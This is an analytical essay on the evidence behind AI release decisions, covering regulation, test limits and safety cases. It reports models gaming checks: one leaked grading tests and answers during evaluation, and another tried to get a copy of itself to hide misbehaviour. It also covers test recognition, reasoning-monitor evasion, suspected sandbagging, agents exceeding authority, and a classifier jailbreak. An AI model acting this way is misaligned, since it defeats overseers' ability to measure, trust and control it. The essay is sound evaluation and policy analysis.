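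A ban would quickly block more useful work if it extended to earlier research. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Some researchers think a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. Glass believes it would also bring mirror life much closer, and one participant at the National Academies workshop suggested treating it as a red line. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) called for an urgent effort to bridge the opposing views. A mirror ribosome cannot reproduce or infect anyone by itself, so the argument for stopping there also depends on an assumption about what other people would do with it, which experiments on mirror molecules cannot test.

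## On what evidence are AI models released or held back?

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so both sides of that debate have to rely on evidence about molecules and on models. An AI developer has the finished AI model and can test it. Yet tests often leave the important question unanswered, and someone still has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government made such decisions on very different evidence. In one case testers had seen the dangerous behavior themselves, and in another officials acted on a single report of a weakness.

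### Who can stop a release

The developer usually decides whether to release a model, under a safety framework it wrote itself. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company also judges whether its model has reached a threshold and what the promise then requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk and allegedly released without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating called for.

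The US government has no general power to license models. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 ruled out an "FDA for AI". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had used that comparison for the oversight they were planning. Nothing in the relevant section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the clause quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order instead told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early access. The scheme lets a developer give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

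The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models that companies volunteer. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers its $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic assessment. But the Commerce Department also administers export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology. In June 2026 it used them to force a model off the market.

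Two states have passed laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both make developers disclose what their models can do, but neither lets a regulator halt a release or require particular safeguards, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. California's law concerns harms of at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but it only requires companies to report what they are doing to reduce the risk.

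The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document what the models can do and to reduce any systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect public health, safety or society across the Union. The authorities gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers do not need its approval before a launch. Just Security objects that neither the Act nor the guidance on it specifies how much risk a company must remove or how to measure the reduction. Companies therefore still have a lot of freedom to decide what is safe enough.

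In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation but has no legal power to block them.

European regulation has delayed some models, though seldom because of evidence that they were dangerous. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research group GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data-protection rules. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

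### Arguments that European law accepts

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, European regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it, even if no test has shown that the model is dangerous. The presumption is theoretical evidence because it relies on the general observation that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer can calculate the amount of computation without testing the model.

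The computation used to train a model is easier to measure than the danger it poses, but it is only a rough guide to that danger. A developer with better methods may produce a dangerous model while staying below a computation threshold, and some models above the threshold may be mediocre. Critics made a similar objection to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor, that used computation as a measure of risk.

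Article 52 lets a provider rebut the presumption with substantiated arguments that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. The burden of proof is therefore on the provider, and a convincing argument would have to explain how the model differs from others of its size. It would not be enough to point out that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous, because the presumption is meant to cover models that nobody has tested thoroughly.

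The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also accepts arguments based on similarity, setting lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Regulators reason similarly about a modified crop that resembles a familiar one, and the argument can fail for the same reasons. For example, people may connect the new model to tools that the old one never had.

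AI models can also change more abruptly than crops do. *After Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than its predecessors, though the company's chief science officer said this did not come from specialised training. The model had improved in many other areas too. Models with similar training can therefore differ greatly in a dangerous ability, so a developer has to measure that ability in a new model before calling the model similar to an earlier one.

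Small differences can also accumulate. If each new model were 5% more capable than the last, and its developer compared it only with the last, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the model that regulators first examined. A developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with one that has had a full assessment.

### Six decisions

The table lists six decisions from 2025 and 2026 with the main evidence behind each.

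| Model | Who decided | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic | Tests that could not show stricter safeguards to be unnecessary | Release with the stricter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | The model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major software | Access for selected organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | One reported way around the safeguards | Suspension for nearly three weeks |
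| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Abilities thought to match those of Anthropic's best model | Limited preview, then public launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Early tests that could not rule out a critical hacking ability | Pause in some work, then release in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Results of its own tests | Release shelved |

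### A danger that testers had seen

Anthropic had the strongest evidence of danger for Mythos Preview, because the model had done the harmful task itself. It could reportedly find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Some of these bugs were decades old and had survived extensive review. Anthropic published an account of the results, and *After Mythos* cites independent assessments that also found a sharp rise in ability. But outsiders had to take some of the evidence on trust, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

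Anthropic gave the model to dozens of organisations that build or run important software, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, so they could find and repair the flaws first. It called this Project Glasswing and committed $100 million to it. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back.

Limited access works only if the company can keep other people out. Within weeks, according to Just Security, there were reports that unauthorised users had got into Mythos. The restrictions on StarLink corn had failed in a similar way. Anthropic was better placed than the EPA had been, because it could cut off an intruder as long as no one had copied the model's parameters.

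Independent experts also expected competitors and open-weight models to match Mythos fairly soon. If they were right, Anthropic's restraint could only delay the danger. The delay was still useful because later models cannot exploit a flaw that Apple or Microsoft repairs in the meantime.

### Precaution without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It applied the stricter safeguards that its framework required for that level of ability, and explained publicly that it was doing so as a precaution.

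Anthropic lacked evidence that ordinary safeguards were enough for Opus 4, so it released the model with stronger ones. Stronger safeguards are easier to justify than a ban. If Anthropic was wrong about the danger, it wasted some money and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists, but everyone else could still use the model.

OpenAI applied a similar standard to Astra in August 2026 and gave up more to do so, because it paused part of its work on the model. In September it classed Astra as Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework, and published its plan for a staged release.

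A developer that follows a "cannot rule out" standard has a reason to test well, because only a good test can justify dropping the precautions. But the standard means little unless the developer also states how much doubt it will accept.

Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of its GPT-5.6 models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI judged Sol to be below the Critical level because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not turn them into a working attack. A claim that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm is called an inability argument, and it is only as strong as the testers' efforts to draw that ability out.

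Sol's unfinished exploit does not reach the Critical level, which concerns what a model can do without human help. But a real attacker may have the skill to finish the exploit, so OpenAI also needed safeguards against misuse. It said that it had spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own system to find weaknesses, and that people would test the system for two more weeks before the full launch.

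A bad test result is easier to act on than a clean record. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its test results. If a model fails seriously even once under realistic conditions, its developer knows the failure is possible. The developer must then estimate how common the failure would be in use, and determine whether a fix removes the cause or only trains the model to pass the test.

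### One way around the safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards and only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic could not claim that Fable lacked dangerous abilities, so its case for release depended on the safeguards.

The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who got slightly past the classifiers would then reach only this safety margin, not the abilities Anthropic most wanted to protect. The drawback was that users had reasonable requests refused.

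Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. When it released the model, Anthropic warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks, and probably a universal one eventually.

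On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

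The evidence was a report from Amazon researchers. They had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. Sexton writes that the warning went to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

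Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested (at least eight) could also write the same demonstration of the exploit. On these results, the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift, meaning no improvement over tools already available.

This is a good answer to the Amazon demonstration, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It is less reassuring about the safeguards in general, because one gap in a classifier is a reason to suspect others, and some of those might give access to more dangerous abilities. Neither the report nor Anthropic's comparison could show how likely that was. The thousands of hours of earlier testing were better evidence on this, because those testers had been looking for any broad way past the safeguards.

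Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. Every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if a single one were enough to recall a model, no developer could release one. Officials would have needed a measure of a jailbreak's severity, and the industry had not agreed on one. Sexton adds that officials took no such action against GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in ability to Fable.

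### How Fable came back

The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return first, on 26 June, to a limited group of American companies and government agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied with the "appropriate safeguards", according to correspondence described in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. Mythos 5 was the less protected version of the model, but only vetted partners could use it, whereas Fable's classifiers had to withstand anyone who tried to bypass them.

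The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

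A 99% block rate protects less against a persistent attacker than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors its users may notice somebody who keeps trying. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, and nobody can infer from it how well the classifier would block others.

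The government did not explain what had made the model safe enough, according to Sexton. Anthropic's account is therefore the main public record of the evidence on both sides. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics argued the suspension gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. For nearly three weeks, the suspension also deprived defenders of a tool for finding flaws.

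Anthropic has since proposed four questions for judging a jailbreak:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many different harmful tasks does it unlock?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It would probably score higher on the last, because asking a model to repair a program takes no special knowledge. With scores like these, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued about specific points.

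### The review of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked but did not order OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

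OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* acknowledges that the company had already shown officials its plans and the models' abilities. A source told CNN that the company and the administration both considered the new model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The argument from likeness therefore counted against GPT-5.6, because officials already thought Mythos was dangerous. They wanted early access to look for threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

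The limited preview began on 26 June, with partners whose details OpenAI had shared with the authorities. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch, which followed two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) does not report the test results or any standard that the model had to meet.

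A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But Lutnick had written a week earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a competitor's two best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. At the time of the preview, OpenAI's executives said the voluntary scheme in the June order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

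The informality also makes the evidence harder to check. When NIH approved the release of altered bacteria and the FDA approved a fast-growing salmon, each had to give reasons that its opponents could challenge in court. When a company agrees to an official's request, the official need not publish any reasons, and the company has little incentive to sue. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said it should not become permanent.

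### Proposals for a formal decision

Just Security would let regulators test a model before its public launch and pause the release if the model crossed a threshold set in advance. They could not interfere with training or earlier testing. Sexton also wants mandatory vetting, by either CAISI or licensed private auditors, and would give CAISI at least $100 million a year. He admits that a government agency might be slow or yield to political pressure, and that private auditors might be lenient with the companies that pay them.

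In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would rely on private auditors. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill does not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it is released.

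## What can tests of an AI model establish?

Under all these proposals, a regulator or auditor would act on test results, as developers already do when they judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A test shows what a model does under the testers' conditions. Any conclusion about harm in the world requires a further inference, which differs for each kind of test.

Testers use four main kinds of test before a release. A question set measures the model's knowledge. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or to defeat its safeguards. A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't.

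| Kind of test | What testers observe | What they must assume to predict harm |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Correct answers to expert questions | People can turn those answers into successful action |
| Agent task | Success at a self-contained job | The same skills work on real targets, which are messier |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists obtain dangerous help | Attackers are no more skilled, patient or numerous than the specialists |
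| Human uplift trial | Whether people do better with the model | Attackers resemble the participants and use similar models and tools |

Some question sets come closer to laboratory practice than others. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built with help from biologists, who wrote up laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that are not online. For each question, the biologists introduced an error into one step and described the result of the experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong. A model that answers well probably has some practical knowledge, but a novice would still have to ask it the right question and then carry out the answer by hand.

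### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks that together imitate the production of a virus. They received goals but no instructions. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

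Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. This result gives no sign of a large benefit from AI, though a difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people less successful.

Other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. A statistical model combining data from all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI modestly reducing the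 chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

Too few people succeeded for a trial of this size to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Given the success rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Underpowered field trials of modified crops can also miss real effects.

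Even so, the study gives strong reason not to infer real-world uplift from knowledge tests. The best models already outperformed experts on several biology question sets, yet they gave novices no large advantage in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. The models made mistakes, especially in one task that needed precise analysis. Some laboratory skill is also physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better in the one task where the researchers could check this.

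OpenAI's threshold for "high" biological risk concerns this kind of help to novices, and by July 2025 the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached it. The trial does not contradict that decision, because it could not rule out a twofold gain, but it does show how much the decision depended on inference from other kinds of test. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that might welcome a finding that the effect is small, though Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

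The result does not settle the question for the models of 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. By February 2026, when the results appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks about four times as long as GPT-5 could, according to estimates in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Programming is not laboratory work, so this only hints at how much more help a novice might now get. People are also learning to use the models better, and developers are connecting them to specialised tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst case. But they also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Repeating the trial would help, but if it took as long to run and publish, newer models would again have overtaken the ones tested.

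### One model, three measurements

Agent tasks are quicker to repeat, but they stop being informative when models become too good at them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. To estimate the time horizon, testers run the model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its success rates.

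Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
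|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

None of the scoring methods is clearly right, because cheating hides the ability that the task was meant to measure. Scoring a stolen answer as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the problem honestly, and scoring it as a success overstates that ability if it could not. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks, which were the most informative.

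METR had few long tasks to lose, since only five of the 228 in its suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. To locate a model's limit, testers need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. In January, METR (2026) had already noted that the newest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, even without the same trouble with cheating.

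METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The forecast is reasonable, but METR relied on theoretical evidence because the direct measurement had failed. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve what METR published, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

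METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

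Critics think that even accurate time horizons overstate what models can do at work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks are scored automatically, seldom punish a mistake and involve no other people or AI agents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show the same gap between test results and performance at work.

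This is less reassuring about hacking than about some other dangers. An attacker can tell at once whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, and can often practise on a copy where mistakes have no consequences. Hacking is therefore more like METR's tasks than most office work is.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's capabilities depend on its context, instructions and tools. A test score therefore reflects the testers' setup as well as the model.

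A model's test score can depend heavily on the software it runs in. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it ran in the organisers' standard software. With software that suited it better, the same model scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Someone who saw only the first score would have underestimated what the model could do.

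A refusal can also look like inability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained a version of it to comply and improved its knowledge of biology, that version scored higher than human experts.

Attackers can also make more attempts than testers do. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a version of gpt-oss trained for hacking would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A thief on a live bank network would probably set off an alarm long before the 367th attempt, but someone searching a downloaded program for flaws could leave the model running all night.

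Even thorough elicitation covers only the methods that exist at the time. The model may later get better tools, and people will discover better ways to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change. This is practical for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict it again. For example, if OpenAI's judgement that Sol could not finish an attack on a web browser no longer held, the company could still restrict Sol.

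### Training a model to be dangerous

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that such models are safe. The National Research Council made the same point about unmonitored fields of modified crops.

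Developers had often tested open-weight models by counting how many harmful requests the models refused. This tests only the published version, which an attacker could modify. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make a dangerous version themselves. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and kept the resulting models private.

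The researchers asked whether the trained models reached OpenAI's "high" level of risk and whether they went much beyond other open-weight models. To answer the first question, they compared the models with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that level. The biology version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. The hacking version scored below o3. In simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, every model failed completely without hints.

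On the second question, they found that at least one other open-weight model usually already scored close to gpt-oss in biology. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the danger but would not significantly advance what open models could do. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached the high level, and the company released it.

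The study measured whether fine-tuning could make the model dangerous, which OpenAI would otherwise have had to assume one way or the other. When Calgene calculated a worst case for gene transfer from its tomatoes, it used pessimistic values for most of the unknowns, so it could hope that the true figure was lower. OpenAI's result is instead a minimum for the worst case, because it measured the best that OpenAI's own staff could achieve, and a more skilful attacker could do better.

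Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why others might do better. Their training data were limited and their software was simple. In the hacking tests, the model often used its time or tools badly or stopped too soon, and better software might correct some of these faults. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for dangerous work. However, the researchers did not give other open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which makes the comparison more cautious.

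Comparing a new model with existing ones can miss a large increase in danger that builds up through a series of small ones. No amount of training would fix this weakness. Wallace and colleagues recognise it and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of how a model will behave, as opposed to what it can do, have a further weakness if the model can detect that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test may then show only how the model behaves when it detects one.

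If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. But if the model recognised nine in ten of these as tests, and would behave well in any test it recognised, only the other 300 were informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the results set no limit on its rate of misbehaviour.

METR saw Sol reason about the test environment while it worked. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because a company that catches such obvious faults would probably also catch worse ones. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Testers who only see a model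 before release cannot tell whether it has fewer faults or is better at hiding them. METR says that telling the difference would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on OpenAI's safety report, says the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitors are one of the main ways to notice that a model has recognised a test.

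A model might also hide its abilities during tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may do this, and describes automated monitors that look for deliberate underperformance. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities gave conflicting results. OpenAI's own scores fell slightly on some tests, while one outside group found large improvements and another found both gains and losses. The blogger suspects that the model was holding back. That is possible, but tests of different skills could easily disagree without any deception, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

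### Present, absent or rare

Tests are best at showing that a model has an ability. Once Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real software, testers could conclude without a theory that it was able to. They only had to check that the success was genuine, and Sol's cheating shows that testers should always do this.

Evidence that a model lacks an ability is weaker than evidence that it has one, but still useful. It is most convincing when testers have tried hard, with the tools an attacker would have, and the model still falls far short. The trained gpt-oss failed completely in simulated networks, which was better evidence than a score just below a threshold would have been. However, that result applies only to the methods of August 2025, and anyone who downloaded the model can still use it with later methods.

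Tests are worst at showing that a rare behaviour will not occur. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

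This is good evidence of an improvement. A model that behaved like Sol would have about a two-in-a-million chance of completing even 20 independent cases without a failure. But 100 cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%, and a widely used model may carry out millions of tasks. OpenAI also designed the test around a past incident, so it may not cover new kinds of failure. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

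## Can a written safety argument carry an AI release?

GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority in OpenAI's test for that behaviour. Anyone who uses that result to justify a release has to explain what it implies about the model's behaviour outside the test, what else the conclusion depends on and what would show it to be wrong. Engineers in several dangerous industries write this explanation as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

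Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They later spread to aviation, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard diagram notation. Engineers in energy and transport had traditionally shown that a product followed fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that these rules gave companies little reason to think through how their own systems might fail. With a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

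### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer also states the conditions under which the claim holds, such as who may use the model and with which safeguards. The main claim is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough to check against evidence.

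*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two kinds of inference. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts and assumes the parts cover the whole claim. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, for example by testing a model on practice puzzles and assuming they represent real computer networks. Calgene made a substitution when it used the rate at which *Streptococcus* takes up DNA to estimate the rate for gut bacteria.

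The developer writes each assumption beside the step that depends on it and lists defeaters, which are specific reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the model does badly on.

### An inability argument, step by step

Goemans and colleagues at the research group GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot significantly help with cyberattacks. The table lists its main steps and what supports each.

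| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Types of attack | Every attack is either conventional or novel | Definition |
| 2. Novel attacks | The developer would notice and stop them in time | Reasoning, and written plans |
| 3. Harm | A model that cannot help with the easiest serious attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones | Reasoning, and expert opinion |
| 4. Tasks | The attacker must find a flaw in a program and exploit it | Experience of past attacks |
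| 5. Proxy tests | A model that could help with these tasks would do well on practice puzzles | Expert opinion, and ideally experiments |
| 6. Threshold | A score below the limit means no useful help | Data on people's scores, and reasoning about the margin |
| 7. Result | The model scored below the limit | Data |
| 8. Effort | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of the tests, and reasoning |

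Only the seventh step rests entirely on observing the model. The first is true by definition, but it leaves a hard problem for the second, because nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. The developer therefore offers a plan to watch for new attacks, revise the case when one appears and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might occur before the developer can respond, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

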